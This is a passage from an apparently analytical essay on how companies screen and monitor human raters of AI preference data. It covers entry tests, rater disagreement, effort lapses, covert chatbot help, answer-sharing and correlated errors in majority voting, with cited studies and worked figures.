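Both kinds of agreement have risen, but nobody is more accurate. The change would also affect a reward model trained on the labels. A Bradley–Terry model would score short and long answers the same on average if the labels were split 50/50, but would score short answers about 1.4 points higher if 80% of labels favoured them. If the company used the majority label from three raters, about 90% of its labels would favour the short answer.

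The same thing could mislead a company checking whether its test predicts later performance. Suppose that in two of every ten pairs at work, the choice also depends on whether the rater prefers short or long answers. Raters who like short answers would agree with the researchers on about 86% of their labels, and raters who like long ones on about 66%. If the company hired everyone and compared test scores with agreement on 500 later labels, it would find a correlation of about 0.67, far above the 0.2 that hiring research suggests for a ten-pair test. The correlation between test scores and accuracy on checkable pairs would be zero. Since tastes may last for months, the company could even take the 0.67 as proof that the test has long-term value.

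Real applicants don't follow one taste so rigidly, and careful researchers try to leave such pairs out. Li's team did this by requiring all four of its researchers to agree. This helps less than it may seem to, because four people can easily agree on a pair that divides the public. If 80% of the public prefers one of two answers, four people chosen at random will all pick the same answer 41% of the time, and four colleagues would probably agree more often.

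Some companies may reasonably want raters who share their researchers' taste. They can write down what they prefer, so that applicants who like long answers can learn to follow it. Without written rules, a company rejects these applicants for failing to guess what its researchers like.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people labelled each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters strongly preferred opposite answers on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

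The researchers then sorted samples of the diverging pairs by likely cause, allowing several causes for one pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing and the like | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

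An entry test could help most with disagreements caused by errors in the answers, since raters may miss an error or disagree about how much it matters. Errors figured in at most a quarter of the pairs on which raters disagreed. But the researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers, and three of them who sorted the same pairs by cause agreed only moderately. They also looked only at pairs on which raters had disagreed. Answers often differ in length even when raters agree which is better, so a difference in length may not be what divided the raters.

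*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) audited Anthropic's public dataset and found a similar mixture. Of the six sources of unreliable labels it lists, some are mistakes by raters and others lie in the pairs themselves, such as a request for travel tips with no hint of what the traveller likes. In some pairs, both answers give harmful advice, and a rater who has to choose between them can't give a useful label, however skilled she is.

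In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested whether the way researchers ask the question matters. They took 720 items from the same Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and had 33 computer science students label them in two formats. The students either compared two answers or rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. Two students judged each item, and the same students used both formats at different times. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

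In the comparison format, two students made the same choice on 59% of items. A student's choice matched the one implied by their own separate ratings of the two answers on only 60%. Only about a quarter of the items on which two students were far apart in one format were also controversial in the other, partly because a harsh and a lenient grader can score the same answer very differently and still both prefer it to the alternative.

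Leaving out the controversial comparisons raised the students' chance-corrected agreement from 0.43 to 0.72. Dsouza and Kovatchev take this as a sign that the remaining data are good, but removing the worst disagreements from any dataset will raise agreement, whether or not the remaining labels are right.

### The harm labels that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues found that 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped after filtering. Their data came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people recruited through Prolific each rated the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Li, Mire and colleagues favoured borderline requests, such as how to reverse-engineer an app to find its security flaws, because they wanted to study disagreement. Verdicts on such requests should flip more easily than verdicts on ordinary data.

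Ghafouri's team grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater, the team divided how much the ratings varied within a theme by how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. It called the half of the raters with the lower ratios consistent. The team then simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking their majority verdict, using 50 as the cutoff between harmless and harmful. Panels of consistent raters gave a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 requests, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11.

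Removing the inconsistent raters probably flipped about 11% of the verdicts (17 out of 150). The published 18.6% matches the two counts added together, 28 out of 150. The share flipped would be higher than 11% if the simulation left out some of the requests.

The filter is also questionable because requests on one theme can range from innocent to dangerous, so a rater whose scores vary widely within a theme may be telling them apart. Someone who gives every question about hacking a 90 would look perfectly consistent. This could help explain why the consistent raters scored requests about 13 points higher on average. Whatever the reason, the filter produced a stricter pool even though it took no account of which requests people considered harmful.

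Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict raters' inconsistency to any useful degree from age, education, politics or psychological questionnaires, so an application form asking for this information would not have identified the inconsistent raters. The researchers also leave open whether filtering the labels would produce a better reward model.

### The case that disagreement is mostly noise

Many engineers treat disagreement between raters as measurement error. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that every pair has a true preference, which raters report with varying accuracy. Their method estimates the true label for each pair and how reliable each rater is, then gives reliable raters more weight and repeats the process until the estimates settle. In training, a pair on which reliable raters split evenly gets roughly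 half the weight that a unanimous pair can get. In their experiments, models trained this way did better than those trained by the usual methods.

There is good evidence that many labels are very noisy. Wu asked 50 people to compare AI answers and then justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page secretly showed the answer the person had rejected. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some wrote confident reasons for a choice they had never made. Their original choices matched the labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56% of the time. Missing a swap doesn't prove that the original choice was random, though, because people could no longer see the two answers side by side.

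Repeated ratings provide more direct evidence. In PRISM, another public dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They collected 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 25 of these involved content on which nobody could plausibly have a real preference. They selected the cases for being inconsistent, so these numbers don't show how common the problem is.

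If most disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent, strict screening discards little useful information. When a rater gives the same greeting 10 points one day and 100 the next, the scores don't reflect a minority view that the company needs to preserve.

### The case that disagreement is information

The opposing argument is that methods like Huang's can't distinguish an unusual rater from a bad one. If 80% of a pool likes short answers, the method would probably treat the shorter answer as the true preference in most pairs that differ in length. Raters who like detail would then look unreliable, even if they read every word and never missed an error. An entry test scored against the researchers' answers has the same effect before anyone starts work. Its effect is also harder to undo, because a company can restore labels it filtered out but has none from the people it turned away.

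Filtering can also hide the problem from later researchers. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to get the individual labels from its creators. The reward models they trained in the usual way favoured one answer almost as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed. A language model trained on those scores would learn to give the kind of answer that only some of the raters preferred.

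Theorists disagree about how much harm this does to users. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, argue that when people's preferences differ, the usual training methods may not satisfy users even on average. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that RLHF satisfies users reasonably well on average if the developer limits how extreme the reward scores are. Neither result makes a one-sided pool of raters safer, because the algorithm can't take into account the preferences of people the company never hired.

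### Telling taste from noise

A company could learn a lot by having raters label some pairs twice, a few weeks apart. If raters match their own earlier choices much more often than they match one another's, something stable about them must account for the difference. Suppose each rater has a fixed chance of choosing a given answer, and luck decides the rest. The share of disagreement that comes from stable differences between raters is then

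(agreement with oneself − agreement with others) / (1 − agreement with others).

If two raters agree on 60% of pairs and a typical rater repeats her own choice on 90%, stable differences between raters account for 75% of the disagreement, and strict screening could do real damage. That share falls to 12.5% if she repeats her choice on only 65%, because most of the disagreement is then noise.

In figures published by Dsouza and Kovatchev, agreement corrected for chance was 0.40 between different students' choices in the comparison format and 0.50 between each student's choices in the two formats. The same formula gives a rough estimate that a sixth of the disagreement came from stable differences between students. The true share is probably higher, because changing the format must have changed some answers. The students also took the same course, so their tastes may have been more alike than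 the public's.

The repeat labels in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* don't allow such an estimate, because each person judged answers to their own questions and no second rater judged the same answers. The researchers dealt with the noise by training and testing their reward model only on the "much better" labels, which people had repeated more consistently. A company that did this would lose some labels on close calls, but it would not exclude anyone with strong, unusual views.

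Repeat labels can't show whether a stable difference is a taste or a bad habit, such as always picking the longer answer because it looks thorough. Pairs in which the longer answer contains a serious error would help tell the two apart.

Some disagreement also follows people's backgrounds, which random error should not do. In *PluriHarms*, people who had seen more abuse online tended to rate requests as more harmful, while men and more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. But all the measured traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits, while the content of the requests explained about 27%. So a company can't capture most differences of opinion by balancing its raters on age, sex and politics.

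The rest of the disagreement isn't necessarily noise, since two women of the same age, education and politics can have lasting and opposite views on how long an answer should be. But noise probably accounts for more of the disagreement than Zhang and colleagues suggest, at least on close calls. Too few datasets include both repeat labels and several raters per pair to say how much.

### What an entry test can fairly examine

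An entry test can fairly check whether applicants find errors and follow rules. For each scored pair, the researchers should be able to name the fact or guideline that makes one answer better. If their only reason is that they all preferred it, they should rewrite the pair, add a rule to the guidelines or leave the pair unscored. In the earlier example, this would remove the two length pairs, so applicants with either taste would be equally likely to pass.

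For checkable pairs, the answer key should come from someone who ran the code or looked up the claim. The most useful pairs probably set a confident wrong answer against a plainer correct one, since Hosking and Blunsom found that people make mistakes in such cases. For guideline pairs, applicants should see the guidelines first and then apply them to new cases. Narrow questions may also work better than broad ones. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators exactly repeated 19 of 24 ratings of whether two answers had the same meaning, but only 16 of 24 ratings of their overall similarity. With so few ratings, that difference could be due to chance.

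On matters of taste, a short test can't even check whether an applicant is consistent. The people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their strong preferences 74% of the time. An applicant who did the same would have a 70% chance of reversing herself at least once on four repeated pairs, so failing applicants for one reversal would reject most ordinary people. A company could still include a few unscored pairs on matters of taste, to see whether the people it hires have a much narrower range of tastes than the people who apply.

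A company that wants to know whether its test predicts accuracy three months later should also separate the later pairs that a fact or a guideline can settle from those that neither can. It should measure accuracy only on the first group. For the second, it should compare the raters' overall split with that of the people who will use the model. Otherwise, a high correlation between test scores and later accuracy may only mean that raters who shared the researchers' taste in the first week still share it in the twelfth.

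## Effort and outside help after the test

Even when a pair has a right answer, a rater may have to run the code, open the link or read the second response to the end to find it. Applicants have good reason to do this on a ten-pair test because a job depends on it. Two thousand pairs later, working at home unsupervised, the same person may skim or ask a chatbot which response is better. Her entry score would then be a poor guide to the quality of her labels, even though it was a fair measure of how well she could judge on the day of the test.

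### What people can do and what they usually do

An entry test, like the Army's hands-on tests, measures maximum performance, while a rater's everyday accuracy is typical performance. Lee Cronbach drew this distinction in the mid-20th century, and Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli applied it to jobs in 1988. In their account, people perform at their maximum when they know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and work for a short enough time to stay focused. All three conditions hold during an entry test, but possibly none of them do over three months of rating at home.

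Sackett's team found that supermarket cashiers' speed on a timed test was a poor guide to their everyday speed. Researchers have since pooled many studies and found that typical and maximum performance correlate at about 0.42. They also confirmed that ability is more closely related to maximum than to typical performance.

In the earlier example pool, a ten-pair test correlates at 0.40 with true accuracy under test conditions. If the figure of 0.42 held for raters, the test's correlation with everyday accuracy would be 0.40 × 0.42, or about 0.17, and a 100-pair test would reach about 0.34. These figures are close to the estimates from hiring research, as expected, because supervisors mostly rate everyday work. The hiring estimates therefore already include much of the loss between test conditions and everyday work, and subtracting that loss from them would count much of it twice.

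The 0.42 may also be too low. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, point out that field studies have often measured the two kinds of performance in different situations or at different times. Some of the gap would then come from those differences in situation or timing.

### A tedious task, watched and unwatched

A laboratory experiment avoided most of these problems. Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, had 138 people look up the prices of computer parts on two retailers' websites for an hour and a half. The researchers blocked the quick-search function, so people had to click through the catalogues and tell apart products with nearly identical names. They chose the task because it was easy to learn and soon became tiresome. Participants worked under ordinary conditions, then for a period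 in which they knew they were being evaluated, and then under ordinary conditions again.

| | Ordinary work, first stretch | Under evaluation | Ordinary work, second stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Correlation of output with a knowledge test | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Correlation of output with interest in the task | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

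People produced about a quarter to a third more when they were being evaluated than during ordinary work. Their effort held steady during the evaluated period but declined during both ordinary periods. The knowledge test predicted output under evaluation much better than ordinary output, while interest in the task predicted ordinary output better. If rating work is similar, an entry test selects people who know how to judge, but their everyday accuracy also depends on whether they can tolerate the work.

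The ranking of participants changed less than these figures might suggest. Output under evaluation correlated at 0.65 with output in the first ordinary stretch and at 0.49 with output in the second. Allowing for noise in the measures raises these correlations to about 0.90 and 0.72, well above the pooled 0.42. However, the session lasted about two and a half hours, too short for anyone to become as bored as a rater in her third month. Eight other people left early because the task was too dull or too tiring, whereas a rater who feels the same way can stay and guess.

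However, people used slightly less efficient search methods while being evaluated than in the last stretch. Klehe and Anderson suspect that nerves or the experimenter's presence distracted them. Some applicants may therefore judge better at work than they did on the test.

A company could try to measure motivation as well as skill. Klehe and Latham interviewed incoming business students about what they had done in past team projects and what they would do in future ones, and treated the answers as a measure of motivation. Classmates later rated the students' teamwork over a term and over five days when everyone knew that evaluation was under way. Ability predicted both ratings, but the interview answers predicted only the term-long one. Teamwork is very different from comparing chatbot answers, and only 79 of the 167 students gave interviews. Still, the result suggests that asking applicants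 how they handled their last dull job might reveal motivation that a test of ten sample pairs can't.

### Guessing on some of the pairs

Liu and colleagues offer a simple way to describe a rater's effort. On a share θ of pairs she is fully committed, and on the rest she picks an answer at random. If she is right on 90% of pairs when she pays attention and pays attention to 70% of them, her overall accuracy is

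0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%.

This is the record of the hypothetical rater in the first section, who scored nine out of ten on her test and then got 78% of her labels right. Either luck on the test or guessing on three pairs in ten afterward could explain the drop. Her employer could try to find out which by giving her a longer test under supervision. If she scored about 90% again, the problem would be effort, which no entry test could have revealed.

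In the same model, raters in the example pool who pass the ten-pair test average about 78% accuracy. If they guess on 15% of pairs, their average falls to about 74%, which is what the applicants who failed could have managed with full attention, cancelling the company's gain from testing. The test also becomes less predictive if some raters guess much more than others. If the share of pairs they attend to has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and is unrelated to their skill, skill correlates at only about 0.80 with everyday accuracy, and the ten-pair test's correlation falls from 0.40 to 0.32.

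Effort may also vary by degree. In a second version of the model, a half-hearted rater reads every pair but notices only half of the difference in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, when two answers' scores are two points apart, a committed rater picks the better one 88% of the time and a half-hearted rater 73%. When the scores are six points apart, the half-hearted rater is still right 95% of the time. She would get ten such pairs in a row right about 62% of the time, so she would usually pass a short check made up of obvious cases.

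### Checks that raters can anticipate

A company can pay raters to work harder. In Liu and colleagues' main model, the company can't see a rater's effort directly, so it estimates her effort from n of her labels and adds a bonus to her basic pay if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. The rater knows these rules and chooses how hard to work by weighing the possible bonus against the extra work.

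An example shows why this is harder than ordinary testing. Suppose raters must get 80% of check items right to pass, and one rater is always 90% accurate, whatever the company does. She fails by bad luck about 7% of the time with 10 check items, 1% with 50 and less than 0.1% with 100. The chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially with the number of check items.

A rater who adjusts her effort in response to the check, however, can let her accuracy fall to 85% when there are 100 check items and still collect the bonus about 93% of the time. With 1,000 items, she can let it fall to 82% and collect the bonus about 95% of the time. More items make a low score from bad luck less likely, so she needs less of a safety margin and can work closer to the passing score. At accuracies near the passing score, though, small amounts of luck still decide whether she passes.

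The company can respond by raising the bar towards the accuracy it wants. Then a rater who does everything the company hoped for is close to the bar as well, and will sometimes miss the bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to

1 / √(n log n),

and that no bonus of this kind can guarantee a faster rate while still drawing out the desired effort. Going from 25 check items to 100 cuts the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.4. In ordinary testing, the same increase could turn a 10% chance of error into a 0.01% chance.

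This uncertainty costs the company money. Raters in the model dislike risk, so they want higher pay to accept a job where they might work hard and still miss the bonus. If they didn't mind risk, a single check item with a suitable bonus would be enough.

Real raters probably don't calculate this finely. Hata's crowdworkers were hardly more accurate with a pass mark of 96% than with one of 70%. The slow rate is therefore better read as a warning about raters who learn what standard they must meet than as a prediction for all raters. Whatever the exact rate, the model implies that a test taken before hiring rewards effort only up to that point. If no later pay or work depends on a check, a rater who cares only about earning money and avoiding effort has no reason to keep trying.

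The finished model's performance can't replace such checks. It reflects many people's work, and according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on assessing and paying preference annotators, it is a delayed and noisy measure of any one person's effort.

A company can partly check a rater's effort without knowing which answer is better by having her label the same pairs twice. Liu and colleagues credit earlier work with a self-consistency check of this kind, based on their first model of effort. If an attentive rater would choose the same answer 95% of the time and doesn't remember her first choice, her two labels match about 90% of the time. If she guesses on 30% of pairs, they match only about 70% of the time. The check can detect random guessing, but it misses raters who follow a lazy rule, such as always picking the longer answer without reading either, because their labels match every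 time.

### Realistic checks and obvious ones

Liu and colleagues argue that a good check item should have an answer that careful people agree on and should look like the rest of the work. If the answer is uncertain, the company can't tell a rater who thought carefully and disagreed from one who guessed. Raters who can spot the check items can be careful on those alone.

To find such items cheaply, the researchers ran a reward model over the pairs awaiting labels and selected those on which it was most confident. They tested this on six datasets that people had already labelled. In most of them, the reward model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. The researchers suggest that experts then review the selected pairs.

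The researchers tested the idea with 90 annotators on Prolific. Some check items were realistic pairs chosen in this way. Others were instructed questions, a common survey device in which the text tells people which option to select. The researchers compared accuracy on the ordinary pairs between annotators who got every check item right and those who missed at least one. The gap was larger with realistic items, so these separated good annotators from bad ones better.

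Effort may not be the whole reason. Anyone who reads an instruction can follow it, but comparing a realistic pair also takes judgement, so an attentive annotator with poor judgement would do badly on both the realistic items and the ordinary work. Whether the problem is effort or judgement matters to a company choosing between a bonus and more training, though not to one that only wants to remove inaccurate raters. The comparison also took place within a single task, so it shows that realistic items can detect poor work while it is happening but gives no evidence that they predict who will do poor work in three months.

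### When an AI helps with the labels

A rater who tires of reading can now have a chatbot do it. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and two colleagues estimated that between a third and nearly half of the Mechanical Turk workers they had hired to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, so the temptation has presumably grown. Good estimates for preference raters are harder to find, partly because a preference label is a single click, with no prose to analyse.

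AI help can improve labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, openly combined human annotators with language models that could look things up. This combination scored 87% and 77% on two measures, compared with 81% and 76% for people working without such help. The advantage was greatest on objective tasks, where a model with the right tools can verify an answer. The paper also reports that only a subject expert could easily judge some pairs, and it describes models as more efficient and reliable than human annotators for maths and code.

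These figures come from a team that organised the help and kept people involved. They may not apply to a rater who secretly pastes both answers into a free chatbot and copies its verdict. The Skywork team found that different language models showed strong biases of their own as annotators. Even accurate verdicts may therefore cause trouble, because if many raters consult the same model, they all acquire its biases and a majority vote no longer removes them. Three raters who are each right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, produce a majority label that is right about 90% of the time. If all three copy a model that is right 85% of the time, each becomes more accurate, but the majority label is right only 85% of the time. On matters of taste, the labels would record the chatbot's preferences instead of the human preferences the company is paying for.

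How this affects the entry test depends on when the rater gets help:

| Help on the test | Help at work | What the entry score measures |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Her own judgement, which also produces the labels |
| No | Yes | Her own judgement, though a model now produces the labels |
| Yes | No | The model's judgement, though she now produces the labels |
| Yes | Yes | The model's judgement, which also produces the labels |

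In the last case, the test might predict later accuracy quite well, but the company could have run the model itself for much less money.

Covert help also undermines some of the checks meant to catch lapses in effort. Pairs on which a reward model is very confident are probably easy for a chatbot too, so a rater who copies a chatbot's answers would tend to pass them. Pairs in which the longer or more confident answer contains a subtle error would be a better check, as long as the rater's chatbot misses the error, but newer models may detect it.

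### Shared answers and borrowed accounts

Applicants can also get help from one another. Liu and colleagues quote an anonymous online post by someone who reported earning almost $2,000 on Outlier, a platform for AI training work, and complained that others had "tried to cheat and scam the system". This is one person's impression, and reliable figures on cheating among preference raters are scarce. But the arithmetic of selection means that even a little cheating can do a lot of damage.

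Suppose 5% of applicants have someone else's answers and are certain to pass. If 27% of honest applicants pass, as in the example pool, the cheats make up about 16% of the people hired. If only 2.9% of honest applicants pass, the share that Li's team at Meta accepted, the cheats make up about 64%. A stricter test screens out more of the weak applicants who are honest, but if the answers leak, it also raises the share of cheats among the people hired. Requiring written reasons, as Li's team did, used to give some protection against cheating, but a chatbot can now write them.

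A partial leak of the answers matters too. The table shows the chance that an applicant who already knows four of the answers scores at least nine out of ten.

| True accuracy | No answers known | Four answers known |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 23% |
| 75% | 24% | 53% |
| 90% | 74% | 89% |

When applicants already know four of the answers, the excellent applicant is only 1.7 times as likely to pass as the average one. The ratio is about the same when a platform allows three attempts.

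An account can also pass to a new owner after the test. The entry score, approval record and any badge then belong to someone who no longer does the work. If a tenth of accounts had new owners whose skill was unrelated to the old owners', the test's correlation with later accuracy would fall by a tenth, from 0.20 to 0.18, which is probably too small a drop for the company to notice. The harm would be greater if, as seems likely, most buyers couldn't pass the test themselves.

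These problems are hard to foresee from a trial run, because the raters in it have nothing to gain by cheating. A company might find that its current raters' scores on a new test match their accuracy, and then start using the test to hire. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) warns that a measure may lose the reliability and validity it showed in research once people see it as a threat. It cites work in which employers scored people twice on the same performance measure, first for research and then for appraisal, and the two sets of scores were sometimes uncorrelated. The same caution applies to later accuracy figures if raters can recognise the check items and know that their pay depends on them.

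### Whether steady work records answer the worry

In long records of image labelling, crowdworkers stayed about as accurate from beginning to end. This may be evidence that effort doesn't usually collapse after hiring, since a collapse should have lowered accuracy.

Those records begin with ordinary paid work, however, so they would not show a drop between the test and the first day. In Klehe and Anderson's experiment, too, output was about the same in the two ordinary stretches, and participants who did well in one tended to do well in the other (a correlation of 0.73). Someone who had seen only those stretches would not have known that the participants could produce a quarter more when it counted. Raters' typical performance may be just as steady and still be well below their test performance.

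Hata's workers also had little to gain by slacking, because each image question took only a few seconds. A rater comparing two long reports can save several minutes by skipping the second, or nearly all the reading time by asking a chatbot, which Hata's workers couldn't do.

The objection has some force. Most of Hata's long-term workers evidently didn't start putting in less effort as soon as they had settled in, even though a three-person vote checked only some of their work. That makes it unlikely that most raters deliberately do just enough to meet the standard. It also suggests that a rater's work habits form early and then last. If so, her first few hundred paid labels would show how hard she usually works, but her entry test would not.

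## Comparing screening designs for oversight data

A company that doesn't want to rely on a short entry test can lengthen the test, pay applicants for a trial, check raters for as long as they stay, or buy several labels for each pair so that no single rater has much influence. We can compare these designs in the example pool, where true accuracy averages 75% with a standard deviation of 6 points. Suppose the company accepts the top 30% of applicants and needs 5,000 labels from each rater it hires.

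### Five designs with the same numbers

In a bell curve, the top 30% average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If a company picks the top 30% by a score that correlates at r with true accuracy, it raises average accuracy by

1.16 × r × 6 percentage points.

The correlation is 0.40 for a ten-pair test and 0.81 for a 100-pair test, so the gains are about 2.8 and 5.7 points. The company has to test an average of 3.3 applicants for each hire. If it pays them at the normal rate, testing costs as much per hire as 33 labels with the short test and 333 with the long one.

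In the paid trial, each applicant labels 250 pairs, 50 of which are check items. The company can use the other 200 labels, so it loses only the check answers, which amount to 167 labels per hire. Fifty check items give a correlation of 0.70 and a gain of 4.9 points.

For continuous checks, the company starts with the ten-pair test and then makes one pair in 20 a check item. After 2,000 labels, it replaces the lowest fifth of its raters with new people who have passed the test. It also gives everyone a 20-pair calibration exercise at the start of the second and third months. All this uses about 330 labels per rater. The table does not include any accuracy gain from calibration, because its effect on preference raters is hard to estimate.

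In the easy case, we assume that the test measures exactly the skill the job needs, nobody's effort drops, and raters make mistakes independently. In the harder case, we assume that skill on the test has a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy at work. For the paid trial, which is closer to the job, the correlation is 0.8. We also assume that one rater in ten starts guessing on every pair a third of the way through the work, and that continuous checks catch them after about 700 labels. When three people label the same pair, their errors have a correlation of 0.2.

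| Design | Extra labels per 5,000 | Accuracy, easy case | Accuracy, harder case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 75.0% | 73.3% | Weak and careless raters |
| Ten-pair test | 33 | 77.8% | 74.9% | Lucky applicants, later lapses |
| 100-pair test | 333 | 80.7% | 76.5% | Later lapses |
| Paid trial with 50 check items | 167 | 79.9% | 77.0% | Changes after the trial |
| Ten-pair test, then continuous checks | 330 | 78.6% | 77.1% | Mistakes made before enough checks add up |
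| Three unscreened raters per pair | 10,000 | 84.4% | 78.2% | Mistakes that most raters share |

The ten-pair test prevents the most mistakes for its cost. In the easy case, it prevents about 140 mistakes per rater and costs as much as 33 labels. Lengthening it to 100 pairs prevents about 140 more but adds the cost of another 300 labels. The long test gives the most accurate individual raters in the easy case. In the harder case, the trial and the continuous checks do better, but by less than the uncertainty in the assumptions. A firmer reason to prefer the trial is that it costs less, because the company gets usable work from it.

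Screening costs much less than voting. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that each annotated pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. At those prices, the long test costs $33 to $233 per hire, while two extra labels on each of 5,000 pairs cost $1,000 to $7,000. These figures exclude the cost of having experts write the answer keys, which a company can spread over many raters.

Cheap labels can also cost more than they first appear to. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with local students at judging whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 labels and students $68.75. Crowdworkers were also cheaper per 100 correct labels, at $59.82 against about $85. But the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers. If they paid all 41 for equal amounts of work, 100 correct crowd labels cost about $136 once the discarded work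 is included.

### When to test and how often

In *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016) compared a one-time test with continuous testing. They took answers from Mechanical Turk workers who had matched phrases to Wikipedia entries and replayed them under three policies. The first used no test. Under the second, each worker answered seven questions at the start, and anyone who got more than one wrong was dismissed. Under the third, a program decided at each step whether to test a worker, assign real work or dismiss the worker.

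| Dataset | No test | Seven questions at the start | Adaptive testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinWiki | 79.8% | 87.5% | 90.8% |
| Rajpal | 84.9% | 86.8% | 87.7% |
| LinTag | 76.3% | 78.4% | 79.6% |

Screening workers with seven questions improved accuracy by nearly eight points in LinWiki and about two in the other datasets. Dismissing inaccurate workers early helped more in LinWiki because some of them answered a great many questions. In the other datasets, weak workers tended to leave on their own after a few questions.

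Testing also left less of the budget for labeling. In LinWiki, the same number of paid answers produced 3,857 labels without a test, 2,895 with the initial test and 2,656 with adaptive testing. The initial test therefore led to about 545 fewer correct labels and about 417 fewer wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong label does more harm than a correct one does good, which Bragg and colleagues assumed. For a client who wants at least 85% accuracy, their scoring rule makes one wrong label cancel the value of 5.7 correct ones.

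The replay shuffled each worker's answers, so it couldn't show anyone getting worse over time. The researchers studied that in simulations. When workers never changed, the best policy was to test only at the start. When workers could stop trying, the program tested them at the start and then inserted about one check item per six questions, adding more after a mistake. Clients commonly use a fixed check rate of 10% to 30% for everybody, which tests proven workers too often and perhaps doubtful ones too little. The value of continuous checks depends mostly on how many raters change. The records of image labellers suggest that most don't, but a company can't tell beforehand which ones will.

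### How shared mistakes weaken a majority vote

If three raters are each right with probability p and err independently, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, or 84.4% for p = 0.75. The company can get the same result more cheaply by asking a third rater only when the first two disagree, which takes an average of 2.4 labels per pair.

Errors are seldom independent, because the same pairs mislead many people. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, a study of AI stock-picking, uses a model of three voters whose errors correlate at ρ. The majority's accuracy in this model works out as

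p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1) × (1 − ρ)² / (1 + ρ),

and the three votes carry as much information as 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 84.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 81.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 80.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 78.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 76.6% |

A correlation of 0.2 removes nearly half the gain. At that level, three unscreened raters are about as accurate as one rater who passed the paid trial in the easy case.

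OpenAI's summarisation project provides a rough estimate of the correlation between preference raters' errors. A single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. If the labelers' errors had been independent, the majority would have agreed 81% of the time. In Zhang's model, this shortfall implies a correlation of about 0.18. Some of the shortfall probably came from the researchers' own mistakes. If the researchers were right 84% of the time, as their agreement with one another suggests, the correlation would be nearer 0.08.

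*Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting* (Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, 2021) tests its formulas on data from 39 crowdworkers who each labelled the same 108 images and were right 63.6% of the time on average. Taking the majority of three votes raised accuracy to 68.3%, and taking the majority of seven raised it to 72.3%. If all the images had been equally hard, seven votes should have reached about 78%. Most workers were wrong on roughly a third of the images, and on those images extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

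Votes by AI models are much cheaper, but their errors overlap too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten AI judges of preference pairs carried about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families or prompts did not remove the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges amounted to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5% of about 1,000 items, which would have happened on fewer than one item if their errors had been independent.

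Better raters make voting cheaper. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis also analyse reviewers at a bank who decide whether suspicious transactions need investigating. The 21 junior reviewers averaged 74.7% accuracy and ranged from 64% to 85%. A standard deviation of 5 or 6 points would produce about that spread, so the example pool is realistic for at least one workplace. Senior reviewers averaged 84.0% and cost 1.5 times as much per vote. To reach 98% accuracy, the bank would need an average of 7.9 junior votes or 4.4 senior votes per transaction, which makes the seniors 17% cheaper. This calculation assumes independent errors, so both groups would need more votes in practice.

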